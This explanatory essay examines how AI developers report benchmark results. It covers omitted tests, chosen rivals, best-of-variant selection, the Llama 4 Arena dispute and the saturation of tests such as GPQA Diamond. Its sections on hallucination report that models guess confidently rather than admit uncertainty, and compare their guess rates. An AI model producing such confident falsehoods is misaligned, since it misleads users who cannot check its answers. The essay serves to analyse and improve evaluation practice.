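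Saturation cannot explain every change. The September card has no section on RiemannBench, a set of 25 research-level mathematics problems, although Mythos 5 had scored only 55.0% on it. The card also omits Blueprint-Bench 2, in which models draw floor plans from photographs. Fable 5 had scored 38.6% on that test, compared with 58.6% for people. The reasons may be practical, such as the cost of running the tests or the terms of access to a private one. The reason stated for the GPQA Diamond plan does not necessarily apply to every omitted test.

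By November the emphasis had moved further from exams. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements from pre-release testing, including a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. In *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Vonk (2026) describes a launch table of fourteen rows and discusses those covering freelance projects, simulated robotics, business workflows, coding, cybersecurity and biology. He does not name every row, so it is unclear from his account whether the table still included any conventional multiple-choice test.

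### Missing rows, empty cells and chosen rivals

The simplest way to select results is to leave some out of the table. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests. By luck, each will probably come out ahead on about ten. Each developer could then publish only the tests its model won, and both tables would be accurate. A reader who saw only one table would conclude that that developer's model was better at everything.

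Empty cells are easier to notice but harder to interpret. In OpenAI's tables, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only Google model, has scores in eight of the 40 rows. Only seven rows, including GPQA Diamond, have scores for all six models. Developers may keep an old test partly because almost every model already has a score on it, so they can fill the row without running a new and expensive evaluation on a rival's model.

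Sometimes the notes explain why a result is missing. OpenAI left the cell for Fable 5.1 empty on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Anthropic had published a score of 77.9% for that model, higher than the 72.6% that OpenAI lists for Astra. But Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading, while OpenAI used an offline version of the test, so printing the two scores side by side would have been misleading. Still, someone who looked only at the table would see Astra in first place and not know that a higher score had been published.

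OpenAI also left the Claude Fable models out of three life-science tests because the models refused most of the questions. This decision, too, is reasonable, though it happens to benefit OpenAI. Refusals are a poor measure of scientific ability, but they would matter to a biologist choosing which model to pay for.

A developer's choice of rival models can change how strong its results look. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its main table compared the model with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of DeepSeek V3. It left out the reasoning models that OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had already released. Maverick's 69.8% on GPQA Diamond looked strong against the models in the table, but DeepSeek-R1 had scored 71.5% in January and o1-preview 73.3% the previous September. Meta could defend its selection because Maverick did not reason at length and was cheaper to run. The comparison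 was fair for a customer who wanted that type of model, but much less fair as evidence of who led the field.

Anthropic has handled comparisons with Google's models in different ways. In its June summary table, it used Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's entry and added the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash's score in brackets where that model did better. The September summary table has no Google column, and the only competitor's model in it is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

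A column can also combine scores from more than one product. Vonk notes that in the November table the cybersecurity and biology scores under Fable 5.2 belong to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards and requires approval. Similarly, three of the scores in OpenAI's columns for Fable, a competitor's model, come from Mythos, as a footnote discloses. In both cases the scores measure what the underlying model can do, but the column heading names a more restricted product. The November table also has seven rows with no score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon.

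### Why a missing score is weak evidence

OpenAI published some results that are unfavorable to its own model, so a missing result was not necessarily left out to hide a poor score. GPT-6 Astra does not come first in five of the 40 rows that OpenAI published. In one of them, Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 57.2%, behind all three Claude models in the row, the best of which scored 65.0%. In another, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from an independent firm, it trails the same three models.

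Anthropic's June card also includes unfavorable results, though some are not in the summary table. The body of the card reports that Fable 5 came second to Gemini 3.5 Flash on a test of financial research, and that it finished a simulated year of running a vending machine business with slightly less money than the older Opus 4.8.

How much suspicion an omission deserves depends on how often developers drop the same test for ordinary reasons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model did embarrassingly badly on some test, and that a developer would leave out such a result 90% of the time. If it would also leave out a perfectly good result half the time, because the test is old or expensive, then the omission raises the chance of a bad result only from 20% to 31%:

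0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.31.

If developers leave out good results on the test only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 69%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why some omissions are more informative than others. In late 2026, readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of MMLU in a frontier model's launch table, but considerably more if a company leaves out a test that every competitor reports and that it reported itself three months earlier.

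Developers also differ in their ordinary reasons for publishing or omitting a result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Indian developers still report MMLU where frontier developers no longer do. This may be because their models are generally smaller and score lower, so MMLU can still tell them apart, even though it no longer separates frontier models. Many older open models also have MMLU scores to compare with.

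The *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) treats a test's disappearance from developers' reports as one sign of decline. The index rates tests on how sharply they separate models, how much room is left for scores to improve, and how widely the field uses them. Use is worth measuring because a test that nobody reports cannot support many comparisons. But use depends on developers' preferences as well as the test's quality. It would fall if developers had outgrown a test, but also if they had dropped a good test because their models did badly on it. The other two measures help to distinguish these cases. If a test still separates models and leaves plenty of room for improvement, developers must have stopped reporting it for some reason other than outgrowing it.

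### Choosing the best of several variants

During development, a company trains many versions of a model, which may differ in their data, their training or the point at which training stopped. Benchmark scores are an obvious basis for choosing which one to release. But picking the version with the highest score partly selects for luck, as does picking the best of several effort settings.

If five variants have the same true ability and luck moves each result with a standard deviation of one point, each result has about an 87% chance of falling below 1.13 points above the true score. The chance that all five do is 0.87 to the fifth power, or roughly 50%, so about half the time the best of the five will be at least 1.13 points too high. The average excess is slightly larger, at about 1.2 points, the same as with five effort settings. It grows slowly as variants are added, to about 1.5 points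 with ten and 2.0 with 27.

These gains are small next to the effect of a different prompt or a majority vote, but they matter because the differences between leading models are also small. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond. A gain of 1.2 points could reverse that order, although nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests it chose Astra in this way. Running each variant five times and averaging the results, as Anthropic does for most of its tests, would cut the gain from luck to about half a point.

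Variants in real development do differ in ability, and a developer should pick the better one. Suppose the true differences between the five variants also have a standard deviation of one point. The winner will then score about 1.6 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. If the developer runs the winner again, its score will tend to drop by about 0.8 points, which should reveal the half that was not real. But the second run uses the same 198 questions, so it cannot detect a model that happens to suit those questions better than other questions on the same subjects.

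The problem is worse if the developer picks the best variant separately for each test. If variant A scores 86% on MMLU-Pro and 80% on GPQA Diamond, while variant B scores 83% and 84%, a table that lists 86% and 84% under one name combines scores that no single variant achieved. Each score is accurate for one variant, and repeating the test on that variant would confirm it. Only someone who ran both tests on the released model would find the problem.

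### Llama 4

Meta faced an accusation of this kind over Llama 4. At the launch on April 5, 2025, the company advertised a second-place rating of 1,417 for Maverick on Arena. Arena ranks models by visitors' votes rather than by multiple-choice questions, so a pleasant style can raise a model's rating. The rating came from a version that the launch material described as experimental and "optimized for conversationality", not from the version people could download.

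Users soon noticed that the Arena version wrote longer, chattier replies full of emoji. Arena's operators then said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and they published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. When they added the downloadable version to the ranking, it placed 32nd.

A Meta spokesperson admitted the difference between the models but treated it as normal practice, telling The Verge that the company experiments with all types of custom variants and describing the Arena entry as a chat-optimised version. Separately, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, said rumours that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets were "simply not true". He attributed the uneven quality users had seen to early faults in the software that various services used to run the model.

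In January 2026 the Financial Times published an interview with Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the launch and had since left to found a company. He said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

LeCun's account is consistent with Al-Dahle's denial, since a team can pick a different variant for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions. LeCun's statement is more credible because he held a senior post and was describing his former employer's conduct. But he did not run the Llama 4 team, had left after disagreements about the company's direction, and did not specify which benchmarks he meant. The Arena entry alone is enough to match his description. It remains unproven whether Maverick's scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond also came from separate variants.

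### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of how companies used Arena, three weeks after the Llama 4 launch. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few large developers could enter several unreleased variants under code names, see the votes, and publish only the result they liked. It identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested in the run-up to Llama 4.

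The researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, to show that luck alone could affect a model's ranking. The copies finished 17 points apart, with four other models between them. They also reported that commercial models appeared in more comparisons than open ones, which gave their developers more data about what Arena's visitors ask and prefer.

Arena's operators disputed much of this. They said their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and was open to any developer, and that trying several versions with real users is a good way to learn which one people prefer. They also argued that the study's simulations exaggerated the benefit of choosing the top-scoring version, since a model keeps collecting new votes after its release and the effect of early luck fades. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the study's authors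 worked at Cohere, which makes Aya Vision and competes on the ranking, and Arena depends on its reputation for fairness and on the cooperation of the large developers.

A rough calculation supports Arena's position on how much luck can raise a rating. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a model's win rate is about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly six rating points in an even contest. The best of 27 equally good variants would then be rated about 13 points too high. That could move a model several places in a crowded part of the ranking, but it could not have moved Maverick from 32nd place to second.

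The larger advantage must have come from real differences between variants. With 27 attempts, a developer can learn what Arena's visitors like and enter the version that best matches those preferences. New votes do not correct for that, because visitors really do prefer that version. They correct the ranking only if the company releases the same model it entered, which did not happen with Llama 4. Arena changed its policy after the episode to clarify what it expects from developers.

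The same selection would be harder to detect on a multiple-choice test. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's entries because the variants had to appear on a website that Meta did not run. A company could test 27 variants on GPQA Diamond on its own computers without telling anyone outside how many it tried.

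## Why developers seek high scores

Testing dozens of variants is expensive, so a developer will do it only if a slightly higher score is worth the money. Customers, investors, journalists, governments and the developer's own managers use published scores. There is good evidence that high scores bring press coverage, but much less that they bring in money.

### Who uses the scores

Customers use scores to narrow a long list of models to a few worth trying. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (2025), a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, found that outside rankings such as Arena had become a key filter for buyers, alongside their own tests. a16z had invested in Arena, so it had some stake in that finding.

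Investors usually can't judge a model's answer about organic chemistry, but they can see that a score of 94% is higher than 91%. Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that technology executives recite their company's MMLU score in presentations to shareholders. Rankings also reach investors as market news. For example, the financial site 24/7 Wall St. ran *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026) on its homepage on September 1, the date of Anthropic's system card for the model. Artificial Analysis had a result ready that day because it had helped Anthropic evaluate the model before release.

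A rank gives journalists a simple headline, even when the lead is tiny. Martindale (2026) wrote in the headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that the model was "narrowly beating Claude Opus 5.5". Opus 5.5 had scored 58 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Google's model 59. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on Arena's rankings, announced Carbon's strong debut in first place in its headline. The article explained that Carbon's four-point lead over another Google model was within the margin of error, so the two were effectively tied.

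Governments were among the first to use benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the main way researchers evaluate models and justify new methods. Officials can now also use scores to compare rival countries' progress, and Hardt writes that language model benchmarks have reached "geopolitical significance".

Inside a company, a score gives managers a target that their teams know how to reach. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive, but that developers know much better how to do it than how to create meaningful tests at the frontier. High scores may also help with recruitment, since many researchers want to work on a leading model, but there is little public evidence on how much they help.

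### Whether scores bring in money

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter writes in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that leaderboard positions are "worth real money (especially from investors)". He offers no data for this, but it is a reasonable guess.

A stock market fall in January 2025 may be the most dramatic direct evidence that benchmark scores affect investors, but it is impossible to say how much of the fall the scores caused. Hardt describes it as following news that "David beat Goliath on reasoning benchmarks", apparently meaning the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek had published R1's scores a week before the main fall, and by then investors were also reacting to how little DeepSeek said it had spent on training and to the sudden popularity of its app. The scores probably helped convince people that the model was good.

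For most launches, it is hard to tell whether a higher score increased sales, because the new model often also arrives with a new price, better abilities and a publicity campaign. A better test would be a case in which the score changed but the model did not. Arena's correction of the Llama 4 ranking comes close, but accusations of cheating accompanied it, and those alone could have put customers off.

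The a16z survey is therefore some of the best evidence on customers, but it relies on what buyers say they do, and it names Arena rather than a multiple-choice test. The value of another point on GPQA Diamond is even less clear, particularly now that developers present other results first. OpenAI gives scores for research mathematics, interactive puzzles and hacking in the opening paragraph of its GPT-6 Astra announcement, and none of these scores come from multiple-choice tests.

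### How rewarding one task can harm another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models a job in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. If the tasks compete for the employee's effort, a larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. One of the paper's examples is paying teachers by test scores, which could lead them to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed salary can then work better than a bonus, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without the bonus.

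A hypothetical team has ten weeks to divide between improving exam scores and making a model more reliable in long conversations, which no published test covers. The benefit of each kind of work is the square root of the weeks spent on it, so the early weeks help most. If the team cares equally about both, it will spend five weeks on each.

Managers then offer a bonus that doubles what exam work is worth to the team. The team now chooses the number of exam weeks, *x*, that maximises

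2√*x* + √(10 − *x*).

The best choice is where an extra week on either task would add the same amount, so √*x* = 2√(10 − *x*) and *x* = 8.

| | Weeks on exams | Weeks on reliability | Exam benefit | Reliability benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Bonus for exam scores | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Same bonus, 12 weeks of work | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 4.65 |

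With the bonus, the exam benefit rises by 26% and the reliability benefit falls by 37%. The total falls by 5%, but anyone who looked only at exam scores would think the model had improved.

The last row shows how the same bonus could be worth paying. If the bonus also leads the team to work for 12 weeks instead of ten, the total is higher than it was without a bonus. Something similar could happen to a whole company if good scores attract investment and the company spends some of it on unmeasured work.

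Holmström and Milgrom's argument also depends on the two tasks competing. Some work may improve both, in which case rewarding one helps the other. Training a model to reason carefully, for example, could raise its exam score and make it more useful to an engineer. Writing thousands of practice questions in the style of GPQA seems less likely to do both. The argument is therefore a good reason to look for neglected abilities, but it isn't enough to show that exam scores have caused developers to neglect them.

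### Why grading by accuracy favours guessing

The second account comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

If a test counts only correct answers, guessing is better than answering "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. A guess with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On GPQA Diamond, a model that guessed blindly on 20 questions would get about five right and gain 2.5 percentage points, more than the gap between many leading models.

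A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs *L* points, the average gain from guessing is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make guessing pay only above some chosen level of confidence *t*, the tester sets *L* / (1 + *L*) equal to *t*. This gives

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50%, three points for 75% (the paper mistakenly lists two), and nine points for 90%. Four-option exams that correct for blind guessing deduct a third of a point for a wrong answer. This corresponds to a threshold of 25%, so guessing is worthwhile if the test-taker can rule out even one option.

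Kalai and colleagues checked the grading rules of ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. One model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is above the stated level.

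"Why Language Models Hallucinate" doesn't blame grading for all false answers. It argues that pre-training produces errors for statistical reasons, even when the training text is accurate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should, by this argument, get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper's argument about grading is meant to explain why later training hasn't removed such errors. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, though it was told to answer only if it knew.

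A sceptic could reply that guessing on a multiple-choice test is harmless, because a model might learn to guess when a test demands an answer and still admit ignorance to a customer. The argument holds only if the habit of guessing carries over into ordinary use, which can't be established from the formula.

Experiments show that rewards during training affect how often a model admits ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But the researchers set those rewards themselves, and outsiders can't see how much published tests influence the rewards companies use in training.

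### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its 3,000 questions have no answer options, so a model can decline to answer. For Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, the firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

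The rate is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. It can serve as a rough guess rate, but some wrong answers are confident mistakes rather than guesses.

Guess rates varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In late October the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra was also second in accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2, so a high guess rate doesn't mean a model knows little.

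The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This deducts one point per error, as a 50% threshold does in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. The next table also shows what the scores would be with a deduction of three points per error. Figures marked "about", and the whole last column, are calculated from the firm's published results.

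| Model | Correct | Wrong | Guess rate | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | About 22% | About 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | About 65% | About 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | About 4.5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | About 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 |

Out of 100 of these questions, Fable 5.1 would answer about 68 correctly and 22 incorrectly, while Argon would answer 48 correctly and two incorrectly. Fable scores 20 points higher on accuracy, but the two tie if each error subtracts one point, and Fable scores 40 points lower if each error subtracts three. A researcher who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable, while a hospital that can't check them all should be much more worried about Fable's 22 errors.

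Carbon's improvement over Argon also shows why accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. Carbon got ten more questions right out of every 100, but it also attempted about 12 or 13 more. The gain may come partly from new knowledge and partly from answering more often.

These results only partly fit Kalai and colleagues' argument. Google had the same reasons to encourage guessing as its rivals, yet its models guessed far less, so competition for accuracy evidently doesn't force every developer to accept a high guess rate. A year earlier, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their guess rates were 81% and 64%, according to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test.

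Publishing the hallucination rate may have given developers a reason to lower it. Martindale's headline about Carbon also called it the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers. Under those weights, a model that knows half the answers and declines the rest can expect to gain from a first guess only if that guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

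### What discourages inflated scores

A developer that exaggerates its lead risks an embarrassing result from an independent tester. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) then gave it 61 on the Intelligence Index, the same score as OpenAI's previous model and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. It did find large gains in Astra's coding efficiency. Artificial Analysis has also moved 60% of its index to tests with private questions or answers, which makes them harder to prepare for.

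The risk of losing public trust deters developers from inflating scores less than one might expect, because the harm is shared among all of them. Reiter suspects OpenAI of adjusting a coding test in its own favour, and cites an outsider who got much lower scores when he ran the test himself. He concludes that even the best leaderboards may not mean much. If many people come to agree with him, honest developers' scores will lose value too, while any company that inflated its results will already have benefited.

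Inflated scores are less useful to developers when customers run their own tests. Fortune (2025) published advice for companies to test models on real customer queries and their own documents, and gave Salesforce as an example. Salesforce says in *First-Of-Its-Kind LLM Benchmark Ranks Generative AI Against Real-World Business Tasks* that it built its own test because most benchmarks don't cover the work a business would give a model. Buyers also consider computing needs, hallucination rates and security controls, according to CIO Dive.

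When customers test models carefully, a public score mainly helps a model get onto the shortlist. After that, a model that does well only on benchmarks will probably lose to one that does the customer's work better. Small companies and individual users rarely have the time or staff for such tests, so scores are likely to influence them more.

Scientific norms inside the companies also matter. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues criticised tests that OpenAI uses in launch tables, although three of the four worked at OpenAI. Anthropic also chose to stop reporting GPQA Diamond despite a high score. But a company that acts alone in teaching its model to admit uncertainty gets lower scores. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the established benchmarks to change their grading, rather than relying on individual developers or adding another test of hallucination.

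### Hardt's defence of competitive benchmarks

Hardt accepts most of the criticisms. In his essay, he lists gaming, narrow research goals and poor transfer to the real world, then writes, "All of this is true." He also argues that anyone who believes AI has made real progress must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked, because competing on them has been the main way the field advanced.

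His best evidence comes from image recognition. Models that ranked higher on the ImageNet test generally ranked higher on other datasets too, even though researchers had competed on it for nearly a decade, reusing the same public data, which should have encouraged methods that worked only on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but used noisy images from the web and was otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

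The accuracy figures did not carry over like this, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that a benchmark is useful for its ranking of models rather than for the scores themselves. This partly answers the worry about incentives. If competition inflates everyone's score but still puts the better methods first, researchers will adopt those methods and the field will improve. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, work on ImageNet also improved performance on tasks that ImageNet did not measure.

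The argument doesn't establish that benchmarks caused the field's rapid progress, which Hardt partly acknowledges when he calls their success a "hindsight observation". Nobody can rerun the 2010s without ImageNet to see whether the field would have advanced faster or slower. Cheaper computing and larger datasets also accompanied that progress, and their effects are hard to separate from those of benchmarks.

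Hardt also doubts that the old stability of rankings extends to language models. The ImageNot study trained every design on the same data, whereas today's developers train on different and mostly secret collections of text. A weaker model may therefore rank higher because its training included more preparation for the test. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order of the strongest ones. As models overtake the people who evaluate them, people who can write new questions and check the answers become harder to find.

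## How a test stops telling strong models apart

A ranking is informative only if the gaps between models are larger than the random variation in their scores. On the older multiple-choice tests, the leading models are now only a handful of questions apart, and the answer key is probably wrong for some of the questions.

### Top scores from 2020 to 2026

The next table lists the best score found at several dates. Testers and protocols differ between cells, so a difference of a point or two means little.

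| Date | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of the test | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 72.6% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | 8.3% (o1, 2025) |
| End of 2023 | 90.0% (Gemini Ultra) | – | 39% (GPT-4) | – |
| End of 2024 | 90.8% (o1-preview) | 89.3% (o1) | 87.7% (o3) | – |
| End of 2025 | Rarely reported | 90.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 93% | 38.3% |
| February 2026 | Rarely reported | 91.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 48.4% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
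| July to autumn 2026 | Rarely reported | 91.6% (Claude Opus 5) | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | 61.4% without tools (Claude Opus 5.5), 65.0% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1) |

GPT-4's 39% comes from *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Most of the figures from the end of 2024 to early 2026 come from Stanford HAI. For Humanity's Last Exam, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives the launch and February scores, Artificial Analysis measured the 61.4%, and OpenAI lists the 65.0%.

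Scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond rose quickly and then slowed. By March 2023, GPT-4 had almost doubled GPT-3's MMLU score, and later models added only about four points before frontier developers lost interest in the test. The slowdown is partly an effect of measuring progress in percentage points. Between o3 and GPT-6 Astra, the best GPQA Diamond score rose by less than nine points, but the number of missed questions fell by about two-thirds, from 24 to 8.

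In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated". Vals AI has since stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models, and Anthropic has stopped reporting it. On Vals AI's list of September 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%. Vals AI asks the 198 questions twice, so these scores correspond to 378, 377 and 375 correct answers out of 396, and Gemini led by one answer. labindex lists a score of 94.1% for the same Gemini model from Artificial Analysis. The difference between the two testers' scores for Gemini is larger than the gap between first and third place on Vals AI's list.

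Scores on Humanity's Last Exam still have room to rise. Its creators wrote at launch that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the best model was still slightly below that in February 2026.

### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* counts a tie between the best models as saturation only near the test's ceiling. If they are tied well below it, Akhtar and colleagues call the test stagnated.

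A stagnated test can become useful again when a new kind of model appears. The slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle test on which models were stuck until new methods arrived. By September 2026, all five models with a score for it in OpenAI's table had reached 97.5% or 98.5%, so the test has probably gone from stagnation to saturation.

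Models can pass the human score on a benchmark and still differ measurably from one another, so the definition of saturation doesn't include reaching human level. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best model passed the experts' score of 81% in late 2024, and the top score climbed for almost two more years.

### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation as a number between 0 and 1. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with how much those two scores could vary by chance.

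To estimate the luck, they treat a test as a sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. A model that would get a share *s* of all those questions right will score a little above or below *s* on any particular *n* of them. The typical size of that deviation, the standard error, is

√(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*).

For a score of 96% on 198 questions, this is 1.4 percentage points, or almost three questions. The gap between two models contains luck from both scores, so its standard error combines them:

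√(*s*₁ × (1 − *s*₁) / *n* + *s*₅ × (1 − *s*₅) / *n*).

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives *R*, and the saturation index is exp(−*R*²). If the first and fifth models tie exactly, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label an index of at least 0.9 "very high", 0.7 "high", 0.3 "moderate" and 0.01 "low".

The researchers take the unusual step of replacing *n* with its square root, so a test of 198 questions counts as about 14. Their 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to keep the largest from looking unsaturated merely because of their size. The square root is a compromise between using the full size and ignoring it, and sampling theory does not require it.

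The five best GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's September table are 96.0%, 95.3%, 94.6%, 93.7% and 93.7%. The gap between first and fifth is 2.3 points. With the reduced sample size, the calculation is

standard error = √(0.0384 / 14.07 + 0.0590 / 14.07) = 0.0832,

*R* = 0.023 / 0.0832 = 0.276,

index = exp(−0.276²) = 0.93.

The next table repeats this with all 198 questions, and also for the five scores Akhtar and colleagues collected in 2025. Those scores ranged from 82.9% for GLM 4.6 to 87.7% for Grok 4.

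| Scores | Sample size used | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 14 | 8.3 points | 0.28 | 0.93 | Very high |
| September 2026 | 198 | 2.2 points | 1.04 | 0.34 | Moderate |
| 2025 | 14 | 13.3 points | 0.36 | 0.88 | High |
| 2025 | 198 | 3.6 points | 1.35 | 0.16 | Low |

The 2025 scores are a good example of stagnation. The test already counted as highly saturated under the researchers' method, even though the best model had missed 12% of the questions. That model's successors later answered most of those questions correctly.

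For September 2026, both sample sizes lead to the same conclusion. Akhtar and colleagues count a gap as real only if *R* is greater than 1.96, which requires a gap of about 4.3 points on 198 questions. The five models are 2.3 points apart, slightly over one standard error. The index is only 0.02 at the threshold of 1.96, so an index of 0.34 doesn't show even moderate separation between the models.

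Luck alone could easily have produced a wider gap. If five equally good models each had an independent standard error of 1.55 points, the top and bottom scores would differ by 3.6 points on average. The real gap is probably smaller because all the models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores.

### Results from 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 tests mentioned in 61 reports from major developers. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had a usable leaderboard, then added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60 tests, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

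A test's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. About 43% of tests released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a modest difference that was not statistically significant when age was analysed alone. Age was a clearer predictor when the researchers analysed all the properties together, though a model with so many properties can fit 60 benchmarks closely partly by chance.

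The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because adding questions reduces the standard error even if the models' scores stay the same. If GPQA Diamond had 792 questions instead of 198 and the same September scores, its index would fall from 0.93 to 0.86. Longer tests do separate models better, so the finding is sensible, but the study would have found some effect of size almost regardless of how the models scored.

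Several supposed protections made no clear difference:

- **Private questions.** Private tests were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample contained only four of them. The slides present their lack of protection as a busted myth, which is too strong a conclusion from four tests.
- **Open answers.** The 28 tests with fixed options and the 31 with free responses had similar saturation and similar ages. This is better evidence, and it suggests that multiple-choice tests do not wear out unusually fast.
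- **More languages.** Multilingual tests were less saturated, but they were also younger, at 33 months on average against 49 for English-only tests. The researchers attribute the difference mostly to age.

Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than other tests of similar age. The study can't establish why, since experts may also write harder questions.

A more basic problem with the headline figure of 29 is that the index behind it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but the top model always meets that requirement under this index. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 even though its top score is only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation but still count the test towards the 29.

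The labels also depend heavily on the reduced sample size. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same label. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore fairly reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but much less reliable as evidence that nearly half are saturated.

The reduction can be very conservative, as Humanity's Last Exam shows. The study found an 11.4-point gap between the first and fifth models on the exam. Counting the exam's 2,500 questions as 50 makes that gap only 1.2 standard errors, which is below the researchers' own threshold. With all 2,500 questions, the gap is almost nine standard errors, so the models clearly differed.

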